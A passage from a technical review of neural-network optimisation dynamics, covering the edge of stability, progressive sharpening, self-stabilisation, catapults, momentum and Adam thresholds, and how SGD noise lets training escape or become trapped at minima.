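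A further experiment showed that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise immediately and stopped only near the new threshold of 300. They repeated the test with a fully connected and a convolutional network and with two loss functions, and each time the sharpness rose until it reached the new threshold or training finished. Before the cut, gradient descent was still moving through the landscape, not sitting at a minimum with a sharpness of 200, and the smaller steps let it enter regions that had been unstable at the larger rate.

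Progressive sharpening is common but not universal. It is weaker in shallow or wide networks and on easy datasets. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, Cohen and colleagues often saw the sharpness fall near the end of training. For two classes, the curvature of this loss with respect to the network's output is

p(1 − p)

where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, this curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.0099. A network can produce that change by enlarging the weights of its last layer, without changing any of its answers. A late fall in sharpness may therefore reflect greater confidence rather than a move to a better solution. The expression is also small when p is close to zero, so a classifier that is confidently wrong is not necessarily at a sharp point. (The other term of the Hessian may still be large there.)

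Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, found a further exception. They trained the same small network with ten optimisers, using batches of 4,096 images and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1, for 200,000 steps each. At the lowest rates the sharpness ended below its starting value, but those runs had made very little progress: 200,000 steps of plain gradient descent at 10⁻⁷ are roughly equivalent to two steps at 0.01. When Lee and Lee plotted sharpness against the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the curves for low learning rates almost coincided, whichever optimiser they had used. The initial fall and later rise thus seem to depend on the network and its data, while the optimiser determines where the rise stops.

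It is less clear why sharpness rises at all. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) say in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* that theory does not yet explain progressive sharpening, and most analyses of the edge of stability assume that it occurs.

### How an unstable run steadies itself

If the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillations should grow until training fails. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why they usually don't.

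In a valley whose walls get steeper in the direction of travel, gradient descent with large steps bounces from wall to wall. From a point on a wall, the downhill direction leads mostly towards the floor, but also slightly back to where the walls are less steep. Over two bounces, the sideways movements nearly cancel while the backward movements add up, which moves the run towards lower curvature. This effect is stronger when the bounces are wider.

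In symbols, let S be the sharpness, u the direction of highest curvature and x the distance from the valley floor along u. To the order that matters here, the gradient is

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇S is the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. The next step changes the sign of x, so the middle term cancels over two steps. The last term depends on x² and doesn't cancel. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term lowers the sharpness. A parabola has constant curvature, so ∇S is zero and nothing stops the oscillation from growing.

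Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two updates:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is tiny, y increases by ηα per step. Once y is positive, x grows exponentially, and the loss eventually rises with it. When x passes √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall. It falls until y is negative. The oscillation then shrinks, the push towards lower curvature fades, and the sharpness begins to rise again.

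For example, if η = 0.01 and α = 50, ordinary descent adds 0.5 to the sharpness at each step. Suppose that when the sharpness reaches 200, the oscillation is a hundredth of the size at which the two effects balance. In a smoothed version of the equations, also from Damian and colleagues, the sharpness then stays between about 180 and 220.

During these cycles, the run keeps making progress in all other directions. Averaged over the oscillation, it behaves like a method that minimises the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. It therefore leaves sharp neighbourhoods without leaving its basin.

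This account relies on an expansion of the loss around nearby points, and it assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is near or above the threshold. The last assumption suits the onset of instability better than the training that follows, because in the 2021 experiments with squared error, each of the six largest eigenvalues eventually rose past 2/η and levelled off just above it.

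The central flow of Cohen, Damian and colleagues describes the averaged path of training as a smooth curve through the middle of the oscillations. It accurately predicted the long-run loss curves of several practical networks, although its derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. The loss along this curve falls steadily even while the measured loss goes up and down. The measured loss is higher because the oscillations keep the weights on the walls of the valley. A short spike in loss at the edge of stability is therefore not evidence that the network has lost what it learned.

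### Momentum and Adam change the threshold

Few people train networks with plain gradient descent. Many use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous movement to each update (this β is unrelated to the one above). On a quadratic loss, each form of momentum has its own stability threshold:

| Method | Threshold | With β = 0.9 and η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
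| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | 136 |
| Polyak momentum on averaged gradients | (2 + 2β)/(η(1 − β)) | 3,800 |

The 2021 experiments confirmed the Polyak and Nesterov thresholds on small networks, where the sharpness rose to each threshold and then levelled off or oscillated around it.

The threshold for averaged gradients looks high partly because this method gives each new gradient a weight of only 1 − β. With β = 0.9, it is the same algorithm as ordinary Polyak momentum at a tenth of the learning rate. A fairer comparison matches the speed at which each method moves down a constant slope. At the same η, Polyak momentum moves ten times as fast as plain descent. Dividing its learning rate by ten makes the speeds equal and gives it a threshold 19 times that of plain descent, so at equal speed momentum can remain at considerably sharper minima.

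Lee and Lee use a general formula that separates the two effects:

S ≈ 2/(η × Q × Γ)

Q is the speed on a steady slope relative to plain descent, and Γ describes how the method combines past gradients. For Polyak momentum with β = 0.9, Q is 10 and Γ is 1/19, which gives the 3.8/η in the table. With large random batches, the sharpness followed this formula at high learning rates for all the optimisers they tried. They left out methods such as Adam, which rescale each weight separately.

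Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Stability therefore depends on the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, trained a network with full-batch Adam. The preconditioned sharpness settled at the stability threshold for averaged gradients, 38/η at the usual momentum of 0.9, while the ordinary sharpness kept rising.

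Examining 200 steps of training showed how this was possible. At a low learning rate, crossing the threshold caused an oscillation with large gradients, which made Adam shrink its steps in the affected directions. This brought the preconditioned sharpness back below the threshold, the oscillation died out, and the run continued into sharper regions. At a higher learning rate, the ordinary sharpness also dropped after each crossing, so the run did move to a flatter region.

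*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that momentum and this rescaling together make Adam such a forgiving optimiser. It uses the same threshold and likewise notes that the ordinary sharpness can keep rising.

Plain gradient descent thus has a firm limit on how sharp a minimum it can settle in, while Adam does not. In the Adam study, Cohen and colleagues found that Adam reached much sharper solutions than momentum in the same number of steps. Its solutions were sharpest at low learning rates, or when the running average adapted quickly. They also cite work by Granziol in which a VGG trained with an adaptive optimiser was 40 times sharper than one trained with SGD. Keskar and colleagues used Adam throughout their large-batch experiments, so the 2/η rule does not cap the sharpness of their networks, and part of the sharpness they measured may come from the optimiser.

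Most of these tests used the full training set, but the Adam study also included a translation model trained with batches of 10,240 examples. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 40,000 steps, which lowered the threshold, 38/η. The preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold and then followed it down. With batches of 1,024, it stayed somewhat below the threshold. A rising learning rate can push a network towards flatter regions, but it can also make training fail, as it did near the end of those 40,000 steps in a second version of the model that is known to be less stable.

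### The catapult

Self-stabilisation starts from a sharpness that has only just passed the threshold. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) studied runs that start well above it. Their simplest model is a linear network with n hidden units, trained on a single example with input 1 and correct output 0. Its output is μ, so its loss is ½μ². Its curvature λ is the sum of its squared weights divided by n, which equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero.

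Full-batch gradient descent on this model obeys two exact equations. In the notation of Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, with a prime for the value after the update, they are:

μ′ = (1 − ηλ + η²μ²/n)μ

λ′ = λ + (ημ²/n)(ηλ − 4)

The run below starts from n = 100, η = 1, μ = 1 and λ = 3, so the starting curvature is 50% above the threshold of 2.

| Step | Output μ | Loss | Curvature λ |
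|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 1.98 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 7.53 | 2.95 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 24.39 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 41.47 | 2.20 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 5.77 | 0.71 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.94 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

At first the curvature barely changes, while the output roughly doubles and flips sign at each step. But the change in λ is proportional to μ² and is negative as long as ηλ is below 4. By step 4 the output is so large that a single update reduces the curvature from 2.20 to 0.71. The oscillation then stops, the loss goes to zero, and the curvature settles at about 0.18, far below both its starting value and the threshold. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

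The outcome depends on the learning rate. From the same start at η = 0.5, the output halves at each step and the curvature ends at 2.98, almost where it began. At η = 1.4, ηλ is above 4, where λ is the starting curvature, so the curvature grows along with the output and the run diverges. The catapult occurs only at learning rates between 2/λ and 4/λ. In experiments on wide ReLU networks with squared error, Lewkowycz and colleagues found that the upper limit was closer to 12/λ. One of their networks, a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, reached its best test accuracy at a learning rate between the two limits.

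The catapult is a clear case of escape without noise, but in this model it doesn't move the weights to a different basin. The only minima are the weight settings with μ = 0, and they form one connected set, because shrinking all the weights towards zero keeps the output at zero and so connects each setting to the origin. The run moved from a sharp part of the valley to a flatter one. Its loss rose 83-fold on the way, so someone who stopped training at step 4 would have concluded that the network was ruined.

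Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults*, describe a catapult as a single round of self-stabilisation. They tested this on the small network that computes v·max(ux, 0), again with a correct output of 0. Every point with v = 0 and positive u is a minimum with sharpness u². They started at u = 10 with a very small v, and set the learning rate for each method so that both had the same threshold and the starting sharpness was 0.5% above it. With plain gradient descent, the sharpness ended just below the threshold. With momentum of 0.9, it fell 3.89 times as much.

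Phunyaphibarn and colleagues attribute the larger drop in sharpness with momentum to a push towards lower curvature that builds up in the momentum and continues to act after the run has become stable. To test this, they switched methods when the sharpness crossed the threshold. Using momentum only before or only after the crossing was enough to make the drop larger than with plain gradient descent. They also saw larger drops with momentum in ordinary small networks trained on 1,000 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

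These runs used the whole training set at each step. With small random batches, spikes can also occur by chance and recur, and the theory of gradient noise covers those. The exact equations come from a very simple network, and they are of little use for predicting how often a large, already trained network would be catapulted rather than destroyed by the same learning rate.

### Does training have to reach the threshold?

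The analyses so far mostly start from a run that is already near the threshold or above it. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, considers these accounts local and tries to explain why a run should approach 2/η from any starting point. The argument rests on an exact formula for one update. Let d be the step and r the curvature in the direction of that step, averaged along it with more weight near its start. The change in loss is

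−½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

A step therefore lowers the loss if r is below 2/η and raises it if r is above. The changes over a run add up to the total fall in the loss, which is finite if the loss has a lower limit. So if the run keeps taking steps large enough that their squared lengths add up without bound, r cannot stay below 2/η by a fixed margin. If the loss also stays bounded above, the average of r, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. In Litman's test of a small network at four learning rates, this average approached 2/η within 4,000 steps.

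The theorem depends heavily on its condition on the steps. On the parabola with a = 20 and η = 0.09, r stays at 20 instead of approaching the threshold of 22.2. This is consistent with the theorem, because the steps shrink quickly and their squared lengths have a finite sum. The theorem shows what must happen to a run that doesn't settle down, but it doesn't explain why network training should go on long enough, or enter sharp enough regions, for this to apply.

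Litman also works out when a run can alternate between two points, as the one at η = 1.2 did between 1.14 and 0.73. Such a pair can branch off from a minimum as the learning rate crosses the stability limit, and the distance between the points then grows with the square root of the amount by which the learning rate exceeds that limit. On the two-minimum surface, a run with a learning rate only slightly above 1 keeps alternating between points close to the minimum, so expulsion can mean a very small displacement.

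Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, offers a model of the whole process that is cheap enough to simulate. It follows the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its half-width x. The half-width obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

so it grows when the sharpness is above the threshold and shrinks when it is below. The centre moves along the average of the gradients at the two ends of the oscillation, which produces the push towards lower curvature. On a small vision transformer, the model reproduced both the loss spikes and the swings in sharpness when training first reached the edge of stability.

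It also explains the size of the first spikes. The oscillation starts very small, so the sharpness can climb well past 2/η before the oscillation is large enough to reduce it. In the model, a larger initial oscillation reduces the sharpness sooner. Marion points out that much of the earlier rigorous theory covers special cases, such as logistic regression on separable data and simple two-layer networks. Edge Flow is more general, but its derivation drops higher-order terms, and Marion has not established precisely when it holds.

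### What a low learning rate means for repair

The learning rate used for a repair also determines which minima gradient descent can stay at. Suppose a damaged network is at a minimum with a sharpness of 150. Full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.02 has a stability threshold of 100, so it will leave the neighbourhood. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, so it will stay. At η = 0.001 the threshold is 2,000, and even a minimum ten times sharper would be stable. People often fine-tune a network at a lower learning rate than they used to train it, partly to avoid further damage. If the network is at a sharp minimum of the fine-tuning loss, the lower rate makes that minimum harder to leave.

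A lower learning rate also changes what the network learns next. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell cars from trucks, using full-batch gradient descent on 10,000 images. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run into two branches, one at the same learning rate and one at half that rate, which doubled the threshold. They compared the branches after equal amounts of training, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps.

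The branch that stayed at the edge of stability made faster progress on mislabelled images and artificially exaggerated ones. The branch with the lower rate did better on typical images and those near the boundary between the classes. Kwag and colleagues saw the same kind of trade-off with other networks and optimisers, but it weakened as the number of classes increased. The result means that a run kept away from sharp regions is not better on every kind of example. Their networks were healthy, though, so it doesn't show which learning rate would best restore a damaged one.

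Stability also matters only if the damaged weights are at or near a minimum of the loss used for the repair, which is far from certain. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input has a high loss on labelled examples of all the other classes. Unless the gradient is zero there, small steps will reduce the loss, however steep the surroundings are. A low learning rate can then slow the repair, but it doesn't trap the network. In very steep surroundings it may even be necessary, because a high rate could make training diverge.

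When the weights really are at a sharp minimum, the obvious way out is to raise the learning rate above the threshold, and experiments that change the rate late in training can test how well this works. The calculation shows only that the run will leave the minimum. On the two-minimum surface at η = 1.2, the run leaves a point with a loss of −0.25 and then alternates permanently between two points with higher losses, about −0.23 and −0.20.

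## Theory of escape by gradient noise

Full-batch gradient descent leaves a minimum only where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. SGD can leave flatter minima too, because its updates are noisy. In published theories, estimates of how long this takes range from a few updates to more than any computer could ever run, mostly because the theories describe different kinds of minimum.

### Why the noise is strongest in steep directions

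The noise in an SGD update comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples. At a minimum of the training loss, the examples whose loss would fall if a weight increased balance those whose loss would fall if it decreased. A random batch rarely preserves this balance, so it pushes the weight one way or the other.

The variance of a single update is proportional to η²/B, as in Hoffer's rule for scaling the learning rate. But a run with a lower learning rate needs proportionally more updates to make the same progress, and their noise accumulates. The total variance over a fixed amount of progress is therefore proportional to η/B, the noise scale. At small learning rates, doubling η adds as much noise as halving B.

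The noise also differs between directions. Under squared error, the gradient on one example is the error on that example times the slope of the network's output. The same slopes, squared and averaged over the examples, make up the Hessian at a minimum with zero loss. If changing the weights in some direction changes the outputs a lot, that direction has both high curvature and strong noise. In a flat direction the outputs hardly change, so the gradients along it vary little between examples.

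Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, approximate the covariance C of the batch gradient near a minimum by

C ≈ H/B

where H is the Hessian. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the entries of C and H had a correlation of up to 0.999. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, study squared error, where the rough approximation is instead

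C ≈ 2L(w)H/B

Their proofs require only a weaker condition, that the overlap μ between the noise and the steep directions stays above some minimum. If the approximation were exact, μ would be 1. When they enlarged a convolutional network more than a hundredfold, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0.

Because of the factor 2L(w), the noise disappears at a perfect fit, where every example's gradient is zero, and grows as the loss rises. If the factor were omitted, the noise would be as strong at the bottom of the basin as on its sides.

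Simsekli and colleagues argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large jumps are fairly common. Xie and colleagues replied that their measurement pooled the gradients of different weights, which naturally vary in size. When Xie and colleagues measured the noise across batches instead, it was close to Gaussian for batches larger than 16.

### Crossing a barrier

On a parabola, noise with covariance H/B makes the weight wander around the minimum with a variance of about η/(2B), whatever the curvature. A steeper parabola pulls the weight back harder, but its noise is also stronger, and the two effects cancel. The weight therefore wanders as far around a sharp minimum as around a flat one, but reaches a higher loss around the sharp one because the sides are steeper.

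To get out of the hollow altogether, the run must climb to a saddle. Xie and colleagues estimate how long this takes by adapting a 1940 result by Kramers on particles that escape from a well by random motion. The average escape time is

τ = (2π/|h_b|) × exp[(2BΔL/η) × (s/h_a + (1 − s)/|h_b|)]

Here τ is the learning rate times the number of updates, and ΔL is the height of the saddle above the minimum. The curvature along the escape direction is h_a at the minimum and h_b at the saddle, where it is negative. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the path.

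The batch size appears inside the exponential, which makes its effect drastic. Take η = 0.064, a barrier of 0.05, and curvatures of 10 at the minimum and −10 at the saddle, so that s drops out. With everything except the batch size fixed, the formula gives:

| Batch size | Exponent | Average number of updates to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | about 1,500 |
| 64 | 10 | about 216,000 |
| 128 | 20 | about 5 billion |
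| 1,024 | 160 | about 3 × 10⁷⁰ |

Raising the learning rate 32-fold along with the batch size would bring the exponent back to 5. But the noise-free stability threshold, 2/η, would then be about 1, far below the curvature of 10, so even full-batch descent would leave this minimum. The formula treats training as continuous motion, so it has no such threshold.

Sharpness also affects the exponent. If the curvature at the minimum doubles to 20 while the barrier and the saddle stay the same, and s is ½, the exponent at B = 32 drops from 5 to 3.75 and escape is 3.5 times faster. The exponent changes with sharpness because the noise is stronger in steep directions. For gradient descent with added noise of equal strength in every direction, the curvature at the minimum changes only the factor in front of the exponential.

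In this account, escape means crossing a saddle into another valley, and normally into a new basin. Xie and colleagues assume that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, that the noise is weak, and that the run settles into a near-equilibrium around the minimum before it escapes. They also assume a single most likely escape route, but if there are several, their escape rates add up. The theory therefore applies to slow escapes and does not cover drift along a flat valley floor.

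To test the formula, they timed 100 escapes at each setting, first on a standard ten-dimensional test function and then in fully connected networks trained on four small datasets. The logarithm of the escape rate varied with batch size, learning rate and sharpness as predicted, for escapes that took from 50 to 100,000 updates. The networks in the main test had layers only ten units wide, so the result is little evidence of how high the barriers are in large networks.

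Xie and colleagues conclude that large-batch training gets trapped near sharp minima because it would need exponentially more updates to leave. This is the best theoretical support for Keskar's explanation of sharp minima, but it fits poorly with the experiments of Hoffer and colleagues, who made the batch 32 times larger and the learning rate 5.7 times higher. In Xie's theory, those changes would raise an exponent of 5 to 28 and make escape about ten billion times slower, yet 32 times as much training was enough to close the accuracy gap. Either the exponents in Hoffer's networks were far smaller, or the recovery didn't depend on crossing barriers.

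The assumption of near-equilibrium is also doubtful, because a network with many weights may take a very long time to reach one. Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, do without it. They use large-deviations theory, which estimates the probability of rare events from the least unlikely way in which they can happen. In the limit of a small learning rate, they find an average escape time whose logarithm is proportional to

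(B/η) × ΔL/√λ

where λ is the sharpness. The batch size and learning rate enter as before, but the square root is questionable. For a single weight on a parabola, under the same noise assumption, the standard calculation gives 1/λ, in agreement with Xie's formula. The error bound on their approximation is also small only if the curvature is nearly the same in every direction, which is untrue of real networks.

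Ibayashi and Imaizumi also use a weaker meaning of escape. They choose a region around the minimum in which the loss is quadratic, and count the run as escaped when it leaves that region. ΔL is the smallest increase in loss needed to reach the region's edge, which may lie well inside the basin.

### Minima that SGD cannot hold

SGD can also escape a minimum without an unlikely sequence of noisy steps. Consider a single weight x whose best value is 0 for every example. Half the examples have a loss of ½ × 28x², and the other half have a loss of ½ × 8x². The average curvature is 18, which is below the stability threshold of 20 at η = 0.1, so full-batch gradient descent multiplies x by −0.8 at each step and converges.

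SGD with one example per batch multiplies x by −1.8 or by 0.2, with equal probability. The average of x² then grows by a factor of (3.24 + 0.04)/2 = 1.64 per update. In general, if a is the average curvature and v is its variance across examples, this factor is

(1 − ηa)² + η²v/B

In a large training set with these two groups, that equals 0.64 + 1/B. The average of x² grows at B = 1 or 2 and shrinks at B = 3 or more. This surface has no barrier. Some batches are too sharp for the learning rate, although the full training set is not, and each overshoot increases the error that the next sharp batch multiplies.

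Wu and colleagues prove a version for any number of weights, assuming squared error and a minimum with zero loss. SGD can be stable there, in the sense that the expected loss stays bounded near the minimum, only if

‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η) × √(B/μ)

The left-hand side is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so many moderately steep directions count as well as the steepest. If a minimum breaks this condition, the expected loss grows at each update by at least the factor

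γ = η²μ‖H‖_F²/B

and the number of updates needed to climb from a small loss ε to a loss of about 1 is roughly log(1/ε)/log γ. With γ = 2, climbing from 0.001 takes ten updates. Climbing a thousand times higher would take only ten more if the quadratic approximation still held, whereas under the barrier formula a thousandfold higher barrier multiplies the exponent by a thousand.

The growth is this fast because the noise increases with the loss, so each chance rise in the loss makes a further rise more likely. Wu and colleagues show that if the noise had a fixed upper limit and the learning rate was below the noise-free threshold, the expected loss near the minimum could grow at most linearly with the number of updates. They also compare gradient noise with noise of the same total variance spread evenly over all weights. Most of the evenly spread noise would fall in flat directions, and it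 would destabilise a minimum less as the network grew.

They tested the prediction by training networks with full-batch gradient descent until training had nearly converged, then switching to SGD at the same learning rate. The minima were stable for full-batch descent, so only the noise in SGD could make a run leave them. Over 200 runs per model, ten updates were enough to reach a region of high loss in every small model they tried. The loss also grew exponentially after the switch in VGG-19 and ResNet-110, two much deeper image classifiers. The test measured only the rise in loss, so it shows that runs escaped the neighbourhood of a minimum but not whether they reached a new basin.

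Wu and colleagues criticise barrier theories because exponentially long escape times cannot explain such fast departures. The criticism is fair if someone applies the barrier formula to these minima, but the formula assumes that the run has already settled around its minimum, and SGD never settles around a minimum that is unstable for it. If SGD has converged to a minimum by itself, that minimum is probably stable for it at those settings. SGD can then leave only through a rare climb over a barrier or after a change of learning rate or batch size. SGD therefore leaves a minimum found by full-batch descent much more easily than one it found itself.

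The instability also weakens quickly as batches grow. No eigenvalue exceeds 2/η at a minimum that is stable for full-batch descent. With μ = 1, such a minimum can violate Wu's condition only if it has more than B/4 eigenvalues near that limit (more than 8 at a batch size of 32, and more than 256 at 1,024), or a larger number of smaller ones.

### Where SGD's threshold lies

Wu's condition ignores the part of the instability that comes from the average gradient, so a minimum can satisfy it and still be unstable. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact threshold for the average squared distance from the minimum, using a quadratic approximation of each example's loss. For a single weight and a large training set it reduces to

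a + v/(Ba) ≤ 2/η

In the two-group example, the left-hand side is 23.6 at B = 1, above the limit of 20, and 18.2 at B = 32.

The general formula involves matrices too large to compute for real networks, but Mulayoff and Michaeli found a simple equivalent. SGD has the same threshold as a method that usually takes a full-batch step but, with probability about 1/B, steps on a single random example instead. At B = 32, about one step in 32 uses a single example, so the threshold is often close to that of full-batch descent. They also proved that a smaller batch never makes a minimum more stable.

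*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) gives a condition for a batch size of 1 that is easier to check: at a stable minimum with zero loss, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is at most 2/η. If the Hessian has 50 eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are zero, full-batch descent can stay at the minimum at any learning rate up to 2, but single-example SGD cannot stay there at learning rates above 0.04. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example with two groups, the sum is 18 and the limit is 20, but the minimum is still unstable. The paper also extends the earlier result on fast escape to any low-loss region that is too sharp, even if no minimum is nearby.

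In an experiment on handwritten digits, Mulayoff and Michaeli trained a network with one hidden layer from large initial weights, so that the nearest minimum would be unstable, and gradually raised the learning rate η to force the run towards flatter minima. The final sharpness was well below 2/η with very small batches and almost equal to 2/η with batches of 32 or more. They point out that an unstable run need not diverge or go far, since it may move to a flatter point nearby. Their threshold therefore marks when a run leaves the neighbourhood of a minimum, though the run may stay in the same basin.

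Their analysis also covers minima where the gradients of the examples average to zero but are not individually zero. If these gradients have a component along the valley floor, SGD follows a random walk along it and eventually gets arbitrarily far from its starting point, at any learning rate. However, the quadratic approximation cannot hold over such distances.

These thresholds describe a run near a minimum, and most of training happens elsewhere. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that settles at 2/η throughout SGD training, as the sharpness does in full-batch training. Their candidate is batch sharpness, the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient. With g for the batch gradient and H_B for the Hessian of the batch loss, it is

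(average of gᵀH_B g) / (average of ‖g‖²)

An update changes the loss on the batch that produced it by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀH_B g. This change is negative on average when the batch sharpness is below 2/η, which is why 2/η is the natural limit. In networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with squared error, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near that value at every batch size. The ordinary sharpness levelled off at lower values, and was lowest for the smallest batches.

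Batch sharpness describes these runs well but does not give an exact stability limit. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that the size of the gradients grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a certain margin. This margin can matter. In the example with two groups, at B = 1 and η = 0.08, batch sharpness is 26.5, above 2/η = 25, yet the average of x² shrinks by 17% per update. Their experiments cover only image classifiers trained without momentum or Adam. Their theorem defines escape as leaving the region where the quadratic approximation holds, which can happen without leaving the basin.

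Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness stays below 2/η by adding noise to Damian's model of self-stabilisation. In that model, the sharpness holds steady when the squared size of the oscillations averages 2α/β, with α for the upward pull of ordinary descent and β for the strength of the stabilising effect. Without noise, the oscillations reach this size only if the sharpness repeatedly passes 2/η. Batch noise keeps them going at a lower sharpness, so the balance shifts down by

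gap = ηβσ²/(4α)

where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction. Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, halving the batch size should double the gap.

In a small fully connected network at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap between full-batch and minibatch sharpness shrank with batch size B as B^−1.27, somewhat faster than the predicted B^−1. The derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, that α and β stay constant, and that the noise is limited. In this model, escape means continually moving away from sharper parts of a valley without changing basins.

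Gradient noise may not be the whole explanation. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law for the gap across their networks. When they replaced SGD's noise with artificial noise added to the full gradient, the sharpness rose to 2/η. It stayed lower only when they instead reweighted the training examples at random, which varies both the gradient and the curvature from step to step. On Liao and colleagues' account, added noise should also lower the sharpness if enough of it points along the steepest direction. The comparison doesn't rule this out. One kind of added noise was equal in all directions and the other ignored correlations between weights, so both may have put too little noise along the steepest direction. If variation in curvature is essential, though, Xie's formula leaves out part of what makes SGD escape.

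### Random catapults

The average over runs can grow even when a typical run converges. In the example with two groups, at η = 0.1 and B = 1, the average of x² rises by 64% per update, yet most runs converge. Two updates, one with a draw from each group, multiply the distance from the minimum by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, so in a typical run the distance shrinks by 40% per update. The average rises only because a few runs draw many sharp examples in a row. The chance that a run ever reaches 100 times its starting distance from the minimum is between 1 in 180 and 1 in 100.

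Gess and Heydecker work out these chances for the simple linear network in which a full-batch catapult lowers the curvature, now trained on one random example at a time. While the output is small, an example with input s multiplies it by about 1 − ηλs², where λ is the curvature. What happens to a typical run depends on

G = average of log|1 − ηλs²| over the examples

If G is positive, a large spike in the loss is almost certain. If G is negative but at least one example has ηλs² above 2, a spike needs an unlucky sequence of draws. If no example has ηλs² above 2, the output can only shrink, so there is no spike.

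When a spike needs bad luck, its probability falls only as a power of the network's width n:

probability ≈ (n/η)^(−ϑ/2)

where the exponent ϑ depends on the data and on ηλ. Probabilities of rare events often fall exponentially with n, which would rule them out in a large network. A small power is very different. In one of their examples, with three kinds of input and ηλ = 3.14, ϑ is about 0.1 and the probability is still about 0.25 at n = 10¹². A sharper starting point does not always make a spike more likely: at ηλ = 3.95 the probability in the same example is only about 0.01.

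The spikes matter because the curvature barely changes until the output becomes very large. Gess and Heydecker prove that a substantial reduction in curvature without a spike is exponentially unlikely. They also show that noise can produce spikes at learning rates where full-batch descent would converge smoothly, and make them unlikely where full-batch descent would catapult.

Training on the same example several times in a row should make spikes more common, because k repeats divide ϑ by k. In the example above, at ηλ = 2.60, four repeats would raise the probability from about 0.5% to about 27%. This prediction comes from the simplified model, and the repeats might damage a real network.

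The model has scalar inputs, a correct output of 0 for every example and a batch size of 1. As in the full-batch catapult, escape means moving to a flatter part of the same valley. Gess and Heydecker extend the results to a ReLU network initialised so that positive and negative inputs use separate groups of neurons. A spike in this network can lower the curvature for one group and raise it for the other.

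Andreyev and Beneventano observed random catapults in ordinary small networks. When batch sharpness was near 2/η, a chance series of unusually sharp batches sometimes set off a spike, after which batch sharpness dropped and then climbed back. They distinguish these catapults from the harmless jitter that SGD shows at any constant learning rate, even in a flat region, where raising the learning rate only widens the jitter somewhat. A jittery loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a run is about to leave a sharp region.

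### Noise as a trap

Noise can also keep a run from escaping. Suppose each update multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected weight grows. But one update of each kind together multiply the weight by 0.9, so in a typical run it shrinks towards zero. Once the weight is very small, the gradient and the noise are too, and the run stays near zero.

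*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that neural networks have many configurations of weights that SGD cannot leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, then with most common activation functions every batch gives them a zero gradient, so SGD can never change them. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one, and SGD cannot escape with any choice of batch, batch size or learning rate.

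A run that starts near such a place may be drawn in, even if the loss is lower elsewhere. Chen and colleagues give a condition for one weight, with the trap at 0:

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

D is half the variance of the noise per unit of training time. It is zero at the trap, grows with distance from it, and is proportional to η/B. If L″(0) is negative, the loss pushes the weight away from 0, but strong enough noise can outweigh the push.

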